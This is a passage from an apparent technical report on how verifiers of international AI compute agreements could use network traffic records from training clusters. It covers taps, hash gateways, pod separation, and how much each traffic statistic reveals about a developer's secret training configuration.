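Traffic would probably help least with detecting light fine-tuning, which both classifiers also had the most trouble with. If the added parameters amounted to 1% of the model in the 512-GPU example, the gradient burst would shrink from 3.83 GB to 38 MB. A verifier may not need to detect light fine-tuning to enforce a rule aimed at the largest training runs, but would need to for a rule against any further training of a dangerous model.

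### Does the work match what the developer declared?

If a developer declares its model and configuration, a verifier can calculate the expected traffic and compare it with the records. This is easier than inferring the configuration from the traffic alone, because the verifier has only one candidate to test. In the studies by Li and colleagues, the calculated volumes came close to the measured ones, so a large discrepancy would need an explanation.

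The comparison can also cover the length of a run. Each step in the 512-GPU example takes about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, so a declared run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.1 million steps, with one gradient exchange each, over roughly three months. If the exchanges continued for a fourth month, the run would have used more operations than the developer declared.

Matching traffic is much weaker evidence that a declaration is true. The 512-GPU run would send the same number of bytes whether it trained on web pages or on biological sequences with the same number of tokens. Biological data matters because the US executive order had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on it. The verifier would need evidence about the content of the run as well as its size and timing.

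#### Taps that record samples of the data

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes taps that log random samples of everything that enters or leaves the accelerators. The samples would include kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs. Computers that both sides have secured would re-run some of these kernels and check whether the samples fit the declared program. The developer's data would stay on those computers, and the verifier would receive only limited results.

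Nobody yet knows how to do the second of these checks, comparing the samples with the declared program, and Baker and colleagues call it an unsolved problem. Their paper is a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review when they released it. They also describe several practical obstacles:

- NVLink is very hard to tap, because its hardware is proprietary and carries terabytes per second. Manufacturers would have to redesign or modify it.
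- Taps on network cards or switches are easier to build, but they observe less. At about 100 GB per second, storing everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so these taps also have to sample.
- Encryption makes the samples unreadable unless the developer shares its keys with the secured computers, or does without confidential computing in normal operation.
- Precise checks might need a tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

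A tap on the outer network would miss most of the bytes in the 512-GPU example. Its samples would still be valuable because they would include gradients, whose values depend on the model, the text and the stage of training.

Baker and colleagues suggest that outer taps could support another method, partial re-execution. The developer hands over the training data and copies of the model saved at different points in the run. The trusted computers then repeat randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether they arrive at the next saved copy. A dishonest developer might invent a plausible history after the fact, but if a tap had recorded part of the gradients at step 40,000, the invented history would have to reproduce those values too. The verifier has to allow for some error, because hardware introduces small random differences that can prevent an exact match.

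Even if these methods work, Baker and colleagues expect them to suit rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation. A dishonest verifier could also use the taps to spy on or sabotage the developer. Both sides would have to inspect the devices and limit what they can transmit.

#### A gateway at the uplink

A training run's collective operations don't normally pass through the data centre's uplink, but results must cross it to be used elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway at the uplink that calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving the site. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer stores the data.

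Later, the verifier selects hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the declared model produced the recorded output. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The gateway can also hash encrypted data, and the developer then keeps the keys and supplies them once they are no longer in use. Encryption is therefore less of an obstacle here than for a tap that has to analyse data as it passes.

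Cankaya and colleagues want the gateway to prevent a developer from getting the results of a secret training run out unnoticed, whether the developer sends them openly or hides them in the timing and headers of ordinary traffic. For example, to use a secretly trained 70-billion-parameter model elsewhere, the developer would have to send its 140 GB of parameters through the gateway, and no declared job would account for them. They don't claim that the gateway would directly detect the training run itself.

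The proposal is only a design, and it covers sites that serve language models to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design depends on physical monitoring to rule out other connections to the outside, and on repeating AI computations closely enough to compare the outputs. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps between accelerators to later work.

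### Do groups of chips stay apart?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests preventing large training runs instead of trying to recognise them. An operator would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. A pod that serves a language model needs to exchange only tokens with the outside, while pods that train a model together have to exchange gradients or activations, which are far larger.

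Scher and Thiergart work this out for Llama 3.1 405B. Its gradients take up about 810 GB at 16 bits each, and a training step lasted 6.2 seconds. For serving, they estimate that a pod can read about 40,000 tokens per second, at 17 bits per token.

| Traffic between a pod and the outside | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Incoming text, when the pod serves the model | 85 KB per second |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB per second |
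| Gradients, with low-communication training | 13.1 MB per second |
| Gradients, with ordinary data parallelism | 131 GB per second |

The limit, equal to 1 megabit per second, allows enough traffic for serving but would make even low-communication training about 100 times slower. The 13.1 MB figure is a rough guess that assumes pods synchronise only every 100 steps and compress each exchange 100-fold. Separate experiments achieved savings of this order, most of them with small models or in fine-tuning, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying the two savings is imprecise.

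A limit meant for the largest models would slow the training of smaller ones less. Under the same assumptions, each exchange for the 70-billion-parameter model would be 1.4 GB and take about three hours at the proposed limit. Without the limit, the pods would synchronise every 12 minutes, so the limit would make training about 16 times slower rather than 100.

Pods could also form a pipeline and exchange activations, which are smaller than gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a pipeline of 128 pods could process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

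Loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days at the proposed limit, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast links briefly, perhaps every 48 hours. Pods could also exchange training updates while the links are open, but these exchanges would be about 28,000 steps apart at Llama's pace, while the DiLoCo experiments synchronised every few hundred steps. Since loading requires only incoming data, the operator could also keep the limit on outgoing data during the openings.

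If the pods really are separate, the verifier doesn't need to work out which chips belong to which run, because a single pod of 128 GPUs, at the speed assumed earlier, would take more than 60 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Traffic provides its most reliable evidence on this question. If a counter shows that a pod sent less than the 11 GB daily limit, the pod can't have sent more than that through the port, even if the data was encrypted. Padding would only raise the count. For the other three questions, the verifier has to interpret a pattern that the developer may have altered.

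The counter has to be accurate, however, and cover every connection. Scher and Thiergart point out that a hidden radio link of 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for distributed training. They therefore propose inspections, cameras and metal enclosures that block radio signals. They expect the whole system to be feasible in less than two years, with mostly existing technology.

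Separation would also restrict some legitimate work. Pods that generate images or video need to send more data than the limit allows, so they would need other forms of oversight. And a developer could still use separate pods to generate text to train another model. Generating text is ordinary inference and needs little bandwidth, so the limit would hardly slow a training method that spends most of its computation on generation.

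## Which traffic statistics could a verifier see without learning the configuration?

A verifier needs only one byte count per pod to confirm that pods stay apart, and that count reveals almost nothing about how a developer trains. Counting the chips in a run or checking a declaration requires more detailed records, which can also reveal the configuration. How much detail a developer can safely release depends on how much of the configuration is secret and what an observer could calculate from each statistic.

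### How secret is a configuration?

Some developers publish their configurations, so anyone who inferred the published figures from traffic would learn nothing new. Meta published its configuration for Llama 3, and DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 supplied most of the numbers for the mixture-of-experts example above.

Closed laboratories and most cloud customers don't publish their training configurations, and Heim and colleagues report that cloud providers design their services so that the providers can't inspect a customer's training settings. Even a developer who plans to publish its configuration may want to keep it secret during the run. The figures are harmless in a report on a finished model, but rivals who saw them months earlier would learn what is coming.

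A rival would gain more from some items than from others:

- The number of accelerators and the length of the run give the total computation. From that, a rival could guess how capable the next model will be and when it will appear.
- The parameter count shows roughly what the model will cost to serve, and so how low its developer could set the price.
- The batch size and sequence length belong to the training recipe. Developers find good values through expensive trial runs, which a rival could then skip.
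- The number of experts and the number chosen per token are design decisions that a rival could copy.
- The sizes of the tensor, pipeline and data groups would save a rival little work, since programs such as ConfigTuner can search for a fast arrangement on any cluster.

These are rough judgements. The group sizes are probably the least valuable item on their own, but they help an observer convert traffic volumes into a parameter count, which is much more valuable.

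Leaks could also harm people other than the developer. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that developers who learn of a competitor's breakthrough may use it to speed up their own work, and that the mere fear of leaks could push developers to hurry. Governments and armed forces that train models would have even stronger reasons to refuse a monitor that leaks. But a rule about the size of training runs can't work if size stays entirely secret, so a verifier will always have to learn something.

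### Measuring what a statistic gives away

Leakage is the drop in an observer's uncertainty about the configuration when the observer learns a statistic. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If configuration i has probability pᵢ in the observer's eyes, the uncertainty is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

When n configurations are equally likely, this is log₂ n, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one if each question halves the list.

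Suppose an observer knows that a run uses 512 GPUs, that the developer divides the work only by tensor, pipeline and data parallelism (TP, PP and DP), that all group sizes are powers of two, and that TP is at most 8. The remaining factor of 512 can be split between PP and DP in ten ways if TP is 1, nine if it is 2, eight if it is 4, and seven if it is 8. That makes 34 possible configurations, or 5.1 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely.

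| What the observer also knows | Configurations left | Uncertainty left | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 | 5.1 bits | 0 |
| TP = 8 | 7 | 2.8 bits | 2.3 bits |
| DP = 8 | 4 | 2 bits | 3.1 bits |
| DP = 8, and TP fills an eight-GPU server | 1 | 0 | 5.1 bits |

An observer who learns that DP is 8 knows that TP × PP = 64, which the developer could have split as 1 × 64, 2 × 32, 4 × 16 or 8 × 8. If the observer also assumes that the tensor group fills a server, they can pick 8 × 8 without more data.

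The amount that leaks therefore depends on what the observer already knew. Most engineers would guess TP 8 for a large dense model on eight-GPU servers, which leaves only seven plausible configurations. Learning DP then leaks 2.8 bits instead of 3.1, but it gives them the full configuration.

A yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit on average, though a single answer can leak far more. If a verifier asks whether DP is 512, "no" rules out one of the 34 configurations and leaks 0.04 bits, while "yes" identifies the configuration and leaks all 5.1 bits. A verifier who wants to learn little should choose questions for which the more revealing answer would itself be evidence of a violation.

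Bits measure uncertainty, not harm. The 34 configurations differ only in group sizes, so measuring what a statistic reveals about the parameter count or the batch size would require a longer list. Bits are most useful for comparing two statistics that a verifier could use to answer the same question.

### From least to most revealing

The table ranks nine kinds of statistic. An asterisk marks an entry based only on reasoning, because no published experiment or deployment has tested what that statistic exposes.

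| Statistic | Question it helps to answer | What it exposes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed links and their capacity* | Could this many chips train one model together? | The largest possible run, and hints about placement | A US reporting rule used link speed |
| Whether traffic between pods exceeds a cap* | Do the pods stay apart? | One yes or no per reading | Calculations for a proposed system |
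| Whether a connected group exceeds a threshold* | Is one run large enough to fall under a rule? | One yes or no per reading, and the date when the answer changes | LLMPrism can group chips into jobs, but nobody has tested a yes-or-no version |
| Daily total for the cluster* | Is activity roughly what the developer declared? | A figure that combines the parameter count with DP | The volume formulas |
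| Throughput of each network card, every second | Which cards work in step? | Step length, and perhaps DP and PP | SkeletonHunter relies on it, but without a published check of the inferred groups |
| Flow records without sizes* | How many chips work on one run? | The number of chips, and most of the group sizes | LLMPrism's grouping step needs no sizes, but its labels do |
| Flow records with message sizes | Does the traffic match the declared model? | DP, PP, the parameter count and the tokens per microbatch times the width | LLMPrism's labels for five jobs, and one measured run worked in reverse |
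| Full traffic matrix, including NVLink | Do all exchanges belong to declared jobs? | All group sizes and the number of layers | Measured maps show the groups; the layer count is a calculation |
| Content | Did the developer use the declared model and data? | Gradients, activations and possibly the text | Proposed taps, with the analysis unsolved |

The ranking isn't strict, because an observer's other knowledge can move a row up or down.

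The US executive order of October 2023 already used the top row. As Heim and colleagues describe, it required companies to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, which didn't require anyone to measure traffic. The computing threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at the 989 trillion operations per second assumed earlier for each. Heim and colleagues also point out that a network's layout shows whether two machines can take part in the same workload.

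Even this row can reveal a little about the configuration. From a list of installed hardware, an observer can learn whether the servers hold eight GPUs. An observer who then assumes TP 8 can narrow the 34 configurations to seven.

#### What to leave out of a flow record

According to *LLMPrism* (2025), the paper on Huawei's system, flow records typically list the switches along the path as well as the fields described earlier. An operator could release some of these fields and withhold others.

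A verifier can count the chips in a run using only the source and destination of each flow and a list of which chips share a server. LLMPrism uses flow sizes to tell pipeline pairs from data-parallel pairs. Without the sizes, it could show which GPUs communicate but not which of the two kinds of pair they form.

The record of which GPUs communicate with each other still reveals a good deal about the configuration. In the 512-GPU example, the GPUs on one rail would form a grid, with eight positions along the gradient ring and eight along the pipeline. With PP 4 and DP 16, the grid would be 4 by 16. The observer could normally tell which dimension is which, because a pipeline has two ends and a ring has none. But if the first and last stages exchange gradients for a shared embedding table, the pipeline also closes into a ring, and the observer could not distinguish PP 4 and DP 16 from PP 16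 and DP 4. Start times would settle the question, because gradients move once per step and pipeline messages move throughout, so an operator who removes message sizes from the data should remove start times too.

*LLMPrism* describes a common collection method in which the switch copies traffic from a port to a storage server. The machine that produces the flow records therefore handles far more information than they contain, and the developer has to trust whoever runs it to discard the rest.

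#### Why long averages don't protect a matrix

A traffic matrix contains only the total traffic between each pair of accelerators, not individual messages. Adding up a whole month of traffic doesn't necessarily hide the configuration, because some ratios between totals stay the same over any period.

In the 512-GPU example, a GPU in the middle of the pipeline sends 300 GB of tensor traffic per step and 0.54 GB of pipeline messages in each direction. According to the formulas, the ratio between the two is

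4 × L/PP × 2(TP − 1),

where L is the number of layers. The number of steps, the number of microbatches and the size of the activations all cancel. The exact ratio is 560 after one step and also after a month. The matrix shows TP = 8 as blocks of eight GPUs on NVLink, so the last factor is 14, and 560/14 gives 40 tensor exchanges per microbatch. Without recomputation, that means ten layers per stage. The matrix also shows eight stages, so the model has 80 layers.

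An observer would need to separate tensor traffic from other NVLink traffic and know whether the switches do part of the addition, but wouldn't have to record individual exchanges.

### When a harmless total gives away the model's size

A daily total for a whole cluster looks much safer, because it doesn't show which pairs exchanged data or when during the day they did. To test this, suppose the operator in the 512-GPU example reports the total bytes sent by all network cards on the outer network each day.

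Each GPU sends 2(DP − 1)/DP × P/(TP·PP) × w bytes of gradients per step. Multiplying this by the number of GPUs, TP × PP × DP, removes TP and PP and leaves

2(DP − 1) × P × w

for the whole run. With DP 8, 70 billion parameters and two bytes per value, that is 1.96 TB. Pipeline messages add 0.48 TB, so the cluster sends 2.44 TB per step. If a step takes 7.2 seconds, the run completes 12,000 steps a day and the operator reports 29.3 petabytes.

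An observer who knows the step time can divide by 12,000 to recover the 2.44 TB. Power readings might reveal the step time, since Gargiulo and Kulp could detect the drop in a GPU's power at the end of each training step. The observer still doesn't know DP. If all the traffic were gradients, DP 4 would imply 203 billion parameters, DP 8 would imply 87 billion, and DP 16 would imply 41 billion. The nine powers of two from 2 to 512 would give parameter counts from 610 billion down to about 1 billion.

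The total leaves only nine candidates, so a rival can use outside knowledge to choose between them. A rival who expects a model of between 50 and 100 billion parameters would choose 87 billion and would learn DP as well. That estimate is 25% too high because the total includes pipeline messages. If another release reveals DP, the rival can choose the same candidate without knowing the model's approximate size. DP alone reveals nothing about the parameter count, but combined with the total it gives a fairly good estimate. A developer who approves each statistic separately could miss this.

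#### Knowledge of the wiring

An observer who adds up the wrong counters will get the wrong total. In the example, a message between two cards on the same switch enters through one port and leaves through another, so adding both directions over all the switch's ports would count it twice. The total would be 58.6 petabytes a day, and the observer would estimate 174 billion parameters for DP 8. A wiring plan shows which ports connect to servers and so prevents this mistake.

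Wiring also affects how much a single port reveals. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports on more than two years of running Ethernet networks with adaptive routing, which, like packet spraying, spreads traffic almost evenly over a switch's uplinks. Because each uplink carries about the same traffic, comparing them doesn't show which GPUs exchange data. But anyone who knows one uplink's traffic and the number of uplinks can estimate the total, so an operator gains little secrecy by releasing one port's count instead of the total.

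#### Repeated readings

Daily totals become more revealing when the run changes. Suppose the developer doubles the run from 512 to 1,024 GPUs by adding eight more copies of the model, and each copy keeps the same number of microbatches. Call the totals per step T₁ before the change and T₂ after it. Pipeline traffic exactly doubles. Gradient traffic slightly more than doubles, from 2(DP − 1) × P × w to 2(2DP − 1) × P × w. Subtracting therefore removes the pipeline traffic and DP:

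T₂ − 2T₁ = 2 × P × w.

In the example, T₂ is 5.16 TB and 2T₁ is 4.88 TB. The difference is 0.28 TB, and dividing it by four gives the correct 70 billion parameters. The observer doesn't need flow records or any of the group sizes.

This calculation works only with accurate totals, because it subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. Random errors of 1% in each total would typically put the estimate off by about 25%. Saved copies of the model, restarts and other jobs on the cluster would add more errors. The calculation also assumes a ring all-reduce.

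If an operator added fresh random noise to each day's total, an observer could average most of it out over a long run, reducing 10% noise to 1% after 100 days. Rounding the totals to broad bands protects them for longer. If the operator reported only that the total was between 10 and 100 petabytes, an observer who knew DP and the step time could estimate only that the model had between 30 and 300 billion parameters, and further reports of the same band would not narrow that range. A verifier could still use such a report to notice that a supposedly idle cluster was busy.

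If the verifier can read the running total at any time, two readings one second apart give the cluster's throughput for that second, which makes the gradient bursts visible. The counter must therefore have a built-in limit on how often the verifier can read it, or the operator must enforce one.

#### Thresholds and licences

Yes-or-no statistics have a similar weakness. If a verifier may choose a new threshold for each question, 17 questions are enough to find the exact size of a run with up to 100,000 chips, because each answer halves the range. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the threshold in advance. Even then, the day the answer changes from "no" to "yes" shows when a large run began.

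Rules can also reveal a traffic statistic without requiring anyone to report it. O'Gara and colleagues discuss licences that let a chip do a set amount of work before its owner has to obtain another, and they list NVLink transfer volume as one quantity a chip could meter. At 300 GB per step, a licence for one petabyte would last about 3,300 steps, or 6.7 hours. The issuer could calculate the NVLink traffic from the time between renewals. Larger licences would make this estimate coarser but would also weaken control over each chip.

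### Releasing a verdict instead of the data

A coarse statistic hides detail even from a verifier who needs it. In the example, a smaller model with more copies could produce the same daily total, so a verifier can't use the total to confirm a declaration of 70 billion parameters and DP 8. Detailed records could provide much better evidence, and the verifier wouldn't need to see them, because a device could examine them and report only whether the developer kept the rule.

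To check a threshold rule, the device would group the accelerators in the same way as LLMPrism and report whether any group was too large. To check a declaration, the device would compare the recorded messages with those that the declared configuration predicts, and the verifier would learn only "match" or "no match". If the developer is honest, the verifier still can't rule out any of the 34 configurations, even though the device tested the exact one. The verifier can therefore learn less about the configuration from a verdict than from a coarse total, while getting the answer to a harder question.

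| Method | What the verifier must trust | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Operator releases a coarse total | The operator's figures, and that the counters cover every connection | That nobody can combine the total with other facts |
| Operator reports only suspected violations | The operator's judgement and independence | The operator, who holds the detailed records |
| Jointly trusted device gives a verdict | That the device receives the real traffic and runs the agreed test | That the device sends out nothing but the verdict |
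| Developer commits to data by hash and opens random samples later | That the taps cover every line, and that the later test is sound | The secure facility that examines the samples |

The second method needs the least new technology. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, rather than hand over all their measurements. Providers often hold the network records already, so no new party would learn the configuration. But Heim and colleagues note that developers and providers often belong to the same company or have close financial ties, which gives them an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports.

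#### What makes a device trustworthy to both sides

When neither the developer nor the verifier trusts the operator, they need a device that both trust. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides agree on a simple, open design, perhaps developed jointly, and use it everywhere. The developer would watch the devices being made, scan them for additions, and take a random sample apart. The verifier would rely on manufacturers it trusts and on tamper-evident enclosures, and would inspect some of the enclosures at random.

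The analysis could also happen on a small separate cluster. The verifier would supply and secure the chips, and the developer would control the room around them. The developer's guards would check that nobody carried out a storage device and that only the expected amount of information left the room. This arrangement suits traffic records because the analysis can wait until the run is over.

A third possibility is to use the accelerators' own confidential computing features. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could use these features to prove one property of a workload without disclosing anything else. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful, because such features have often failed. They cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. A verifier would also need the features to resist attacks by the chip's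 owner, who has physical access and perhaps the resources of a state.

It is also hard for both sides to trust any single chip. According to a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, who could alter the silicon itself or swap a part inside the package. Such a flaw can't be repaired once the chip is in use.

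#### Doing without a shared chip

Cankaya and colleagues designed their uplink gateway so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre with a passive splitter that gives the developer a copy of the light. The developer can recompute every hash and confirm that the line carries nothing else. Another component resets the timing of the hashes so that delays can't carry a message. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the gateway needs, using a coin-flip protocol in which neither side controls the outcome.

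An operator could also use hashes for traffic records inside the cluster, though nobody seems to have tested this. The operator would hash each day's flow records, give the verifier the hash, and later open the records for randomly chosen days inside a secure facility. The hash would stop the operator from rewriting the records afterwards, but would not show that they were accurate when hashed. Checking their accuracy would still require a tap or counter that the verifier trusts.

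Hashes also do a poor job of hiding facts that have few possible values. If a developer handed over the hash of its three group sizes, the verifier could hash all 34 possible configurations and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer has to add a long random number before hashing and reveal that number only in the secure facility. The number and timing of hashes can also reveal information. One hash for each transfer would let the verifier count the transfers, while one hash per day would not.

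#### What a verdict can still leak

A dishonest device could encode the configuration in its verdicts. Six yes-or-no answers have 64 possible patterns, more than enough to identify one of 34 configurations. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting a result to a few bits. A developer that has kept the rule would also notice almost any coded message, because it expects "compliant" every time and the message would contain false alarms. The device would also have to answer on a fixed schedule, since the delay before an answer could otherwise carry information.

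False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose a test wrongly flags a compliant developer 3% of the time, the device runs it once a month, and each alarm entitles the verifier to see the flow records. If the errors are independent, the developer has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, which would expose the records that the verdict was meant to keep secret. The two sides could agree to run a second test inside the device before anyone sees the records, or to let the developer first try to explain the alarm with a less revealing statistic.

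The most serious risk is that someone reprograms a monitoring device to answer a different question. A device that receives full flow records to check whether a run exceeds 10,000 chips could instead report the group sizes or identify which customer trains what. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that monitoring built for the largest models could also be used to watch people who use the hardware legitimately. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, a US government design of the 1990s that gave agencies access to encrypted calls and was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns. They suggest that devices should accept only updates that several governments have approved.

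They also describe a way to enforce a size limit without a verdict. Each accelerator would have a cryptographic identity and exchange data only with authorised chips, up to a cap that a regulator could adjust. The regulator would know the cap but receive no traffic data. However, a few compromised chips could pass averaged gradients between groups that appear separate. To detect this, a verifier would again need traffic records or a device that examines them.
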